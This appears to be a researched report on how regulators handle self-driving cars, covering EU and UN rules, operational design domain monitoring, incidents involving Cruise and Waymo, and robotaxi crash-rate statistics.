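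The exemption is in Article 2(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024. For high-risk systems in products covered by the laws listed in Annex I, Section B, the only articles that apply are Article 6(1) (classifying systems as high-risk), Articles 102 to 109, and Article 112 (reviewing the Act). Those laws include the EU's general vehicle-approval law and Regulation 2019/2144 on vehicle safety, so a robotaxi company doesn't have to show that its driving system meets Article 10.

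Articles 102 to 109 amend those older laws, with Article 109 amending Regulation 2019/2144. When the Commission writes detailed rules under that regulation for AI systems that are safety components, it must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, including those on data. The Commission's 2022 rules for driverless vehicles are of this kind, so requirements on training data could enter car law when the Commission next revises those rules. The duty applies to the Commission rather than to manufacturers, and "take into account" gives the Commission a lot of discretion.

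The current EU application form is vague about training. Under "safety concept", a manufacturer must outline its software architecture and explain the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined". A company with a learned system could hardly answer without mentioning training, but that part of the form has no entry for training data.

The UN has made a similar choice outside its vehicle forum. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence*, UNECE's general guidance on products that contain AI, excludes autonomous wheeled vehicles because other arrangements already cover them.

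### End-to-end driving and the pressure to look inside

For years, the usual design for a self-driving car was a chain of modules. One located the car on a detailed map, another identified the objects around it, another planned a path, and the last turned that path into steering and braking. Some modules, especially the one for recognising objects, were learned, while engineers wrote much of the rest by hand. If the car hit a cyclist, investigators could check each module's output to see whether the system had missed the cyclist or had seen them and planned badly.

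An end-to-end system uses a single AI model for the whole task, from perception to decisions. In an October 2026 paper for the UN working group, Japan said that these systems can respond more flexibly to traffic, and that they cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. It also said that it is harder to see how they reach a decision, to reproduce a particular behaviour, or to find the root cause of an accident.

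Some existing forms of oversight are less informative when one model does everything. ITF wants authorities to evaluate localisation, scene understanding, path planning and control separately as well as together, which is harder with such a model. The EU form's block diagram of the software would also show less if most of the system were a single block. The scenario tests and in-service reports would still work as before, which is the main advantage of writing the rules neutrally.

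No binding EU, UN or US rule seems to have changed so far because of end-to-end driving. Japan proposed that the working group identify the issues, discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group has asked for a mandate to amend the two UN texts in at least two rounds, with final drafts due by January 2029.

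The UN forum's AI group is moving somewhat faster, but it is working on guidance. The forum first discussed a paper on the subject, UNECE's *Artificial Intelligence and vehicle regulations*, in 2018. The group's draft reference document, UNECE's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists risks at each stage of a system's life, including model training and data management. It also notes that current rules may need to be reviewed because AI raises its own testing and updating problems. The final version will include guiding questions and answers and should reach the forum as a formal working document in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

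The most concrete proposal is from the Netherlands, which in October 2026 suggested an "AI Management System", an additional set of company procedures covering data, model development, validation and changes to the model. Authorities would regulate how the company manages its AI rather than set technical requirements for the AI itself. The Dutch also present this as a way to avoid re-approving model updates, so regulators would look more closely at training in general and less at each new version.

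ITF's recommendations put more emphasis on the data itself. ITF wants companies to collect and handle training data in a transparent and verifiable way, so that others can find biases, errors, privacy problems and signs of tampering. It also wants public authorities or approved third parties to be able to check that companies obtained and processed the data ethically. It calls for guidance on synthetic data, which can fill in rare situations but may introduce its own biases. ITF can't make binding rules, and its report came out of an expert meeting in January 2023, before the UN texts existed.

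ITF also warns that manufacturers who know the test scenarios in advance can build a system that does well on them and worse elsewhere. This is easier with a learned system, since a company can add the scenarios to the training data. ITF proposes continually updating and randomising the scenarios, which would let regulators protect their tests without auditing the training data.

American regulators have shown less interest in new requirements. NHTSA has listed 15 possible chapters for its updated voluntary guidance, on subjects from work zones to crashworthiness, and none is specifically about training. The agency does study training, and its *Research and Rulemaking Activities* mentions a research update on "artificial intelligence training and validation methods".

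As of December 2026, self-driving law doesn't cover training data, model size or learning methods, but it does cover how companies develop and update their systems. Regulators had good reasons to prefer testing how the systems drive, but approval authorities also lacked a way to audit training, and the UN forum is still working on one. The lack of training rules therefore doesn't show that regulators studied training and found that they didn't need to control it.

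## How does a vehicle recognise the edge of its domain, and what does it do there?

A written domain limits a car only if the car can detect, while moving, whether it is still inside. Annex II, section 3 of the European Commission's 2022 regulation requires the driving system to recognise its domain's conditions and boundaries, detect and respond when a condition is no longer met, and anticipate exits. When it reaches a boundary, it must bring the car to a safe stop and warn the remote operator, if there is one.

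The manufacturer sets the boundaries, but the conditions the system has to recognise include these seven:

- rain and snow
- time of day
- light intensity, including when lights are in use
- fog and mist
- road and lane markings
- road category, such as the number of lanes and whether they are separated
- geographical area, if the domain has one

The list omits standing water, dead traffic lights and roadworks. Elsewhere, the annex treats roadworks, crashes and emergency vehicles as things the system must detect and respond to inside its domain. A flooded street could therefore be either an obstacle to drive around or a limit of the domain, depending on how the manufacturer defined the domain.

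A car must anticipate leaving its domain because it takes time to stop. The EU wants these safe stops to involve braking of no more than 4 metres per second squared, except in a severe failure. At that rate, a car doing 40 mph needs about 40 metres and 4.5 seconds to stop, and a car doing 65 mph needs about 105 metres and 7 seconds. Those figures are for stopping in its own lane, and reaching a shoulder or side street takes longer.

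### Maps, forecasts and sensors

Engineers can build in some limits before the car leaves the depot. The geofence and the map restrict its routes to the permitted area and road types, and a clock is enough to enforce the permitted hours.

This works as long as the map is right. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) describes a system that checks by comparing the lane lines and landmarks it measures with those the map predicts. It feeds any mismatch into a Bayesian network, a model of how the probabilities of different events depend on one another, which estimates whether the car has left its domain. Sun tested the system in a driving simulator, with some regions marked as outside the domain, and on data from real driving.

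Other conditions change over minutes or hours and affect a whole district, so staff can act for the entire fleet. They can close particular roads to the cars when a storm is coming, or pause the service. According to AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), Waymo said National Weather Service alerts are one of several inputs to its weather monitoring. Waymo didn't answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to flooding not caused by weather, such as a burst water main.

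The car itself has to detect conditions that change within seconds, such as a fog bank or a stretch of worn lane markings. It can measure some of them directly, and it can also detect when the range of its cameras or laser sensors is shorter than usual. Training a separate detector for each condition takes a great deal of work, and adding a condition to the domain requires another detector.

In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) tested whether a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text, could use written descriptions to recognise domain conditions in photographs without special training. The team, which included researchers at Volkswagen, collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 features, covering signs, road markings, scenery, weather and hazards such as signs that are hard to read. They measured recall,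 the share of the features that a model named correctly.

The wording of the request made a large difference. When OpenAI's GPT-4o got all 232 labels in a single list, its recall was 40%. Splitting the list among five "experts", each a separate request with its own labels and reasoning steps, raised recall to 73%, but it took over 24,000 tokens (word fragments) of instructions per image, which would be slow and expensive in a moving car. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 36%, and asking it to identify the type of road first lowered it to 22%, because an early mistake restricted the later answers.

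With the best prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73%, about the same as GPT-4o. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 67%, and Molmo, a smaller open model, scored 45%. Ünal and colleagues consider 73% too low for an on-board monitor, because a missed condition could let the system drive where it shouldn't. They think the models are more useful for checking a route before service begins, when people can catch the errors.

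A monitor can also be too sensitive. On a second set of street images with broader categories, Gemini found 98% of the features, but only 71% of its detections were correct. In a car, each false alarm could cause an unnecessary stop in dense traffic. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do much better. The test also used single photographs, mostly taken in daylight, whereas a car can track a scene over time.

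### More combinations than anyone can test

A vehicle has to recognise combinations of conditions as well as individual ones, because conditions interact. A car may cope with heavy rain or darkness alone but not with both on a road with worn markings.

If a domain has ten attributes, such as rainfall, light and lane width, and each can take five values, there are 5^10, or 9,765,625, combinations. At one simulated minute each, a company with a thousand simulators could run through them in a week. But one successful run of each combination proves little. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one run in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 runs in a row without a failure. Doing that for every combination would take the same thousand simulators about 56 years.

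Real domains have far more than ten attributes. If each of the 232 features in Ünal and colleagues' list could be either present or absent, there would be more than 10⁶⁹ combinations. Many of these can't occur, but far too many would remain.

Testers of conventional software often settle for covering every pair of values. About 50 well-chosen tests can do this for the ten-attribute domain, but they would miss most problems that occur only when three conditions combine.

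Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects to this shortcut for a different reason. A learned system will always make some mistakes, so what matters is how often it makes them where people will use it, and tests chosen to cover pairs do not reflect how common each condition is. Wiesbrock's example is a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% if the numbers are reversed. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, it would score 90.7%. A driving test set with too much sunshine would distort the result in the same way.

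Wiesbrock proposes adding probabilities to the description of the domain. The modeller lists the things a vehicle can meet and their possible values, estimates how often each value occurs, and describes the dependencies between them, such as summer being warmer than winter. Algorithms then calculate how likely the combinations are. Testers can use this model to draw representative cases, calculate how many they need for a given quality target, and check whether the training data is balanced. Wiesbrock demonstrates the modelling on automatic trains.

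Testing everything is impossible, so the method supports a statistical claim about the whole domain instead. That claim depends on the probabilities in the model. If the modeller leaves out city-wide power cuts or makes them extremely unlikely, the tests will almost never include one.

### Slowing, asking, pulling over or stopping

When conditions get worse, a car can slow down, ask a person for help, pull over, or stop where it is. Slowing is the least disruptive, and the EU regulation lists a lower maximum speed as one way to handle difficult conditions. Once the car reaches the edge of its domain, the regulation requires it to stop.

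A vehicle can request help from a remote assistant. Waymo's "fleet response" agents respond to requests from the driving software in certain situations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Under the EU rules, a remote operator can change the route, order a safe stop, or confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the car is stationary. After a safe stop, the operator can ask the system to move the car to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h. The operator may not drive the car, because the system has to keep performing the driving task.

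The EU requires the car to stop in "the safest possible place taking into account surrounding traffic and road infrastructure". The car must signal what it is doing, for example with its hazard lights. It can move off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone.

Each option has risks. A car that slows down is still driving into the problem, and a request for help takes time and needs a working connection. Pulling over means moving the car when something is already wrong, and stopping in the lane may block an ambulance.

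The EU also requires the system to record each request to a remote operator, each reply, and the start and end of each safe-stop manoeuvre, with the time, position and reason. The list of events has no separate entry for leaving the domain, so if the system doesn't notice that it has left, the log may not show when that happened.

### Cruise and the pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet at up to around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

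In late January 2024, Cruise released a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the system's normal response to a side impact was to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software did not keep track of her.

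The street and the weather were within the car's domain, so the fault was in how the car exited, not in how the domain was written or detected. The car had already stopped, and staying there would have been safer than finishing the manoeuvre meant to make it safe. Cruise recalled 950 cars that November and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after similar crashes.

The case also shows a gap in the EU's wording. After a crash, the system must aim to stop and then reach its safe stopped state, in a place chosen with traffic and infrastructure in mind. The clause doesn't mention checking for a person under the car, although the general duty to give the highest priority to human life should cover that check.

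The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023. It found that the cars were not safe to have on public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise first showed officials the video only up to the initial stop, and the officials learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise staff had tried to play all of it over a poor internet connection and hadn't pointed out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

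### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it can go, and waits for the reply. During the outage, so many cars asked at once that the requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

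Delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If assistants could handle ten requests a minute and fifteen arrived, after 20 minutes there would be 100 in the queue and a new one would wait ten minutes. Cars stuck at junctions would block other robotaxis, which might then need help too. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than the shortage of staff alone would. He also pointed out that if the power cut had taken down all wireless communications, no assistant could have reached the cars.

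*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Waymo had 829 cars driving in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., so there were almost two stoppages per car on average. According to SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters at two fires, one of them at the substation. San Francisco also told the Public Utilities Commission that its 911 dispatchers had faced long waits.

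The cars detected the dark signals well enough, but the domain was badly written. Waymo had planned for single dark junctions but set no limit for a whole district going dark with too few remote assistants. The imaginary Detroit service did require a working cellular connection, but not an available person at the other end of it. The exit was also poor, because many cars had already stopped in the road by the time Waymo paused the service and told the fleet to pull over and park.

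Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described it to Fortune (2025) as an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Smith argues that how the cars wait for help affects their level of automation. A car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopped state while it waits is at level 4. A car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't is arguably at level 3, because it depends on a person to resolve the situation. Smith has pressed SAE for four years to set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition, which can currently include stopping in a lane.

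Waymo can now tell its whole fleet about a regional power cut, so that the cars cross dark junctions without requesting human confirmation. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution in its early days. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to disclose how many remote operators it has for each car. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argued that the outage showed a need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

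### Flooded roads and closed ramps

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car met deep water on a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. The water swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), based on Waymo's own account, records that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The sensors had worked, but the software handled the exit from the domain badly, slowing the car when it should have stopped it.

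On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to narrow the "approved scope of operation" of all 3,791 recalled cars, excluding more of the conditions in which they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reports that the permanent remedy was still in development on 11 May. A company can therefore shrink a domain within hours, even when a proper repair takes weeks or longer.

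The smaller domain did not keep the cars out of floodwater. In Atlanta that May, AJC videographer Rachael Knudsen took a Waymo during a storm, and it got stuck three times. The car first tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, where a remote agent had to reverse it out. About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed and stalled for several minutes before getting out by itself. Finally it stopped in water under a bridge. Knudsen said the Waymo had taken the right lane, where the water was deeper, while cars in the left lane were getting through more easily.

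On the Atlanta ride, the car failed both to detect the limit of its domain and to exit safely. By Knudsen's account, it didn't sense the water ahead. It also sought safety in a church car park that it hadn't checked properly. Waymo said the flooding had come before any official flash-flood advisory, which meant the weather restrictions hadn't given the cars enough warning. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that two more Waymo cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco during the mid-November rain.

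Waymo's trouble with freeway closures was more clearly a failure of detection. On 11 and 19 April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times without recognising the signs, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. The closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could still have kept the cars away. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the problem, and recalled the cars in June.

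The corrections weren't enough. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 south of San Francisco. A day later, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These incidents led the DMV to ban Waymo's cars from freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, before it considers lifting the ban, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

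### The UN wording on driving outside the domain

A car often has to drive a little way outside its domain to stop safely. A rule banning this entirely would force it to stop in a flood or in the middle of a junction, but a loose rule would let a company treat the boundary as optional.

In 2026, the UN group on automated driving disagreed over how its guidance should describe operation outside the domain. The guidance explains to authorities how to apply the two new UN regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lists the changes from a compromise in one subgroup. "The ADS" became "an ADS feature", and "violation" became "failure to meet the ODD conditions". The drafters also added an "or" between two points on operation outside the domain.

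These edits affect who is at fault, and when. A car may have one feature for motorways and another for city streets, each with its own domain. When it turns off the motorway, it leaves the first domain and may enter the second, so saying that the whole system is outside its domain would be misleading. The word "violation" also suggests that someone broke a rule. If a storm arrives sooner than forecast, a car can end up outside its domain through no fault of the company, which still has to show that the car responded safely.

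The group also discussed proposals on remote assistance and the safe stopped state at its session in April and May 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It aimed to finalise the guidance in July and formally submit it to the UN vehicle bodies in September and November.

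## Have robotaxis kept to a fixed domain been safe?

Waymo's cars have crashed far less often than human drivers in the cities where they operate. Waymo's own researchers, a reinsurer and an insurance-funded institute have all found this, though they disagree about the size of the gap. The evidence mostly covers one company on city streets. Most of its rivals don't publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, and even Waymo has driven too few miles to show whether its cars are involved in fewer deaths.

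### Waymo's count

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta.

Waymo counts crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports that NHTSA requires under its 2021 Standing General Order. It then estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

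| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anyone injured | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the two counts are calculated from those. The ranges treat Waymo's crashes as a random (Poisson) count and the human rate as exact, so they account for chance but not for a badly chosen benchmark. The last row is based on only three crashes, and that number could grow because Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in that category and marks the case "unknown" until it gets one.

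Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, 96% fewer than the 404 expected at the human rate. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, 48% fewer than the expected 169. A car has less control over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind than over whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo developed the method in two peer-reviewed papers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first, in 2024, covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes, according to the literature review in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The second, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and broke the results down by crash type. Waymo applies the same methods to its newer data, but the figures on its website don't go through peer review each time.

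### Matching the human drivers

Waymo's researchers build the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human total, while a robotaxi fleet usually has one car in each crash. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo with the lower figure would make its cars look much worse than they are.

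The researchers then weight the human crash rate by where Waymo's cars drive. For example, if humans have two crashes per million miles in a quiet suburb and six downtown, and split their driving evenly, their average is four. If Waymo does three-quarters of its driving downtown, the right comparison is five. Dense areas generally have higher crash rates, so this adjustment tends to raise the human rate and make Waymo look better, but leaving it out would compare Waymo's downtown trips with other people's suburban ones.

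The final adjustment accounts for crashes that people never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that these make up 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. The unreported share may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

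### What outsiders found

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The study began with 1,692 federal crash records from all the robotaxi and testing companies, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates, incidents off public roads, crashes of cars under manual control and events that weren't crashes left 736.

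The three researchers then read each account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They settled disagreements by discussion. Even counting the ones they weren't sure about, only 22% of the crashes met this standard. Of those, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period. They had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

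The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 3% higher in Austin, but Waymo had only two crashes there in about half a million miles.

In San Francisco, the safety comparison depends heavily on the benchmark. Waymo's website uses a human rate there of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues used about 1.3. Part of the difference comes from Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and location. Their IIHS benchmark also covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo was operating mainly in San Francisco itself. Some of the public data may also be wrong, because the official mileage for the area jumped in 2024. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the weak San Francisco result may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to the police.

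A rough way to test Waymo's result is to compare its own injury rate, which includes minor and alleged injuries, with IIHS's much lower estimate of the human rate. Even though this comparison is unfair to Waymo, its rate is 55% lower than the human one (0.67 against 1.49).

IIHS judged the crashes independently but had to use Waymo's own mileage figures. Teoh and Kidd had also worked with Waymo researchers on a 2025 checklist for this kind of study. Their IIHS paper is a preprint submitted to a journal.

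Insurance claims are a third kind of evidence and don't rely on police reports. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results as 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with newer human-driven cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Liability claims mainly count crashes that someone blames on the insured car, so they should favour a fleet that other drivers often hit from behind.

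Empty cars also affect the injury figures. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS crash sample had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. About 55% of the crashes with occupied Waymos caused only property damage, compared with 81% of those with empty ones. If the empty cars' crashes had caused injuries as often as those of occupied cars, the IIHS reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to about 74%. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its reduction in crashes with airbag deployment is just as large.

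Critics such as Streetsblog USA also object that the average human driver is a low bar, because that average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues agree that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a deployment safe. In simulations, Waymo uses a stricter standard, an unimpaired driver with their eyes on the hazard, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate.

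Professional drivers would be another useful standard. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. But robotaxi companies had to report minor contacts that an Uber driver might never mention, so the two sets of crashes weren't closely comparable. Waymo says no public source yet has both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

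### How many miles it takes to say anything about deaths

Deaths are so rare that a fleet's driving a long way without one is only weak evidence of safety. If deaths happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So after n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

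In 2023 the US traffic death rate was 1.26 per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

| Miles driven without a death | Highest plausible rate, deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- |
| 50,000 | 6,000 |
| 7.1 million | 42 |
| 50 million | 6 |
| 238 million | 1.26 |

The first row is the 50,000 miles that California requires at each testing stage for a light vehicle. Driving that far without a death is consistent with a death rate nearly 5,000 times the human one. Driving that far without a crash is also weak evidence of safety. At the IIHS human rate, drivers would average 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance, so about four in five would finish without one. The test miles can reveal obvious faults and give engineers something to study, but they can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver.

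Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND Corporation, that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher than the 2013 rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. The estimate suggested that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by driving them before release. Waymo's much larger fleet drove more than 90 million miles in the first half of 2026, but only because regulators had already let it operate.

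Waymo's 271 million miles would meet the standard in the table if nobody had died in a crash involving its cars. One death would raise the required distance to about 376 million miles, and two would raise it to 500 million. Waymo doesn't list deaths separately from serious injuries. It says it hasn't driven far enough in its current cities for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The national rate is also an imperfect match for city streets and for the way Waymo counts crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving the 50 million Waymo miles in the study would have had one fatal crash on average, and about a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of deaths in the IIHS sample is therefore very weak evidence that Waymo's fatal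 crash rate is lower than that of human drivers.

At the same human rate, 271 million miles of driving would produce about six fatal crashes. Waymo's count of serious-injury and fatal crashes combined is three. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, and none about 0.2% of the time. The strength of the evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is below the human rate therefore depends on how many of its three crashes were fatal.

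Waymo pools the miles from all of its software versions, because splitting them up would make the results less certain. This treats the versions as a single unchanging driver. A new version would start with no miles of its own, so the evidence for its safety would have to come from its similarity to earlier versions and from Waymo's pre-release tests.

### The companies that don't report their miles

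NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not the distance they drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it "impossible to know" how often vehicles from companies other than Waymo crash. It found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars in the federal data, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

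In April, IIHS (2026) wrote to NHTSA about the crash-reporting order, the only national one for these vehicles. IIHS researchers want NHTSA to require mileage by month and location, with driverless and supervised miles listed separately. They also want one clear record per crash, standard injury and crash categories, and fewer redactions. They had been reading every account by hand, which took too long to continue as fleets grow. Waymo supports stronger reporting requirements, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

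Since June 2025, NHTSA has fixed part of the problem by setting higher damage thresholds, so companies no longer have to report trivial contacts such as scraping the underside of a car on a driveway. But it still doesn't collect mileage, even as it relaxes other limits. KIRO 7 reported that when the agency cleared Zoox to charge for rides in its vehicles without steering wheels, Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that there was "no data behind the promises".

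Researchers can learn a little about safety without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types for all driverless operators with the mix for human drivers, and its findings are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But the mix doesn't measure how often crashes happen, so a company with a reassuring mix could still crash twice as often as everyone else.

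### Driving past stopped school buses

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and other traffic has to wait. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). Bus cameras recorded the Austin cases.

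NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo finished installing a software fix across its fleet in November and formally recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December. The fix didn't end the violations. Austin's schools told NHTSA that five incidents happened in November after software updates meant to solve the problem, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). In one, a car drove past while a student was still in the road.

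The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools during pick-up and drop-off until it could guarantee that the cars would obey the law. This would have slightly reduced the domain, by a few hours a day around known places. Waymo refused, saying that there had been no collisions, its cars handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week, and it was confident they did better than human drivers.

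The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January. It preliminarily found that a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

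In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency noted that most of the incidents happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March. That period includes the summer holidays, when fewer school buses run, and NHTSA hasn't yet published its conclusions.

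Nothing about the setting would have put these cars outside their domain. On 12 January the weather was clear, the road was dry, and the car was on an ordinary city street. The violations don't appear in Waymo's safety statistics because nobody was hit. A fleet can therefore have a very good crash record while repeatedly breaking a rule meant to protect children, and a regulator looking only at crash rates would miss the violations.

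Waymo's claim that its cars do better than people around school buses is hard to verify because the company hasn't published how many buses its cars met or a comparable rate for human drivers. The buses' cameras also record violations by human drivers, so the school districts could help produce a fair comparison if Waymo shared its encounter data.

In a separate accident on 23 January 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a stopped vehicle near an elementary school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that its model of an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining whether the car should have been driving more cautiously around a school at drop-off time. Waymo's model doesn't test this, because it starts the human driver in the same situation.

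### How much of the record is due to the domain?

None of these studies measured how much the operational design domain contributed to safety. Waymo has no driverless miles outside its domain, so researchers can't compare its cars' safety inside and outside it. A low crash rate could come from good driving, easier conditions, detailed maps, or a combination of these.

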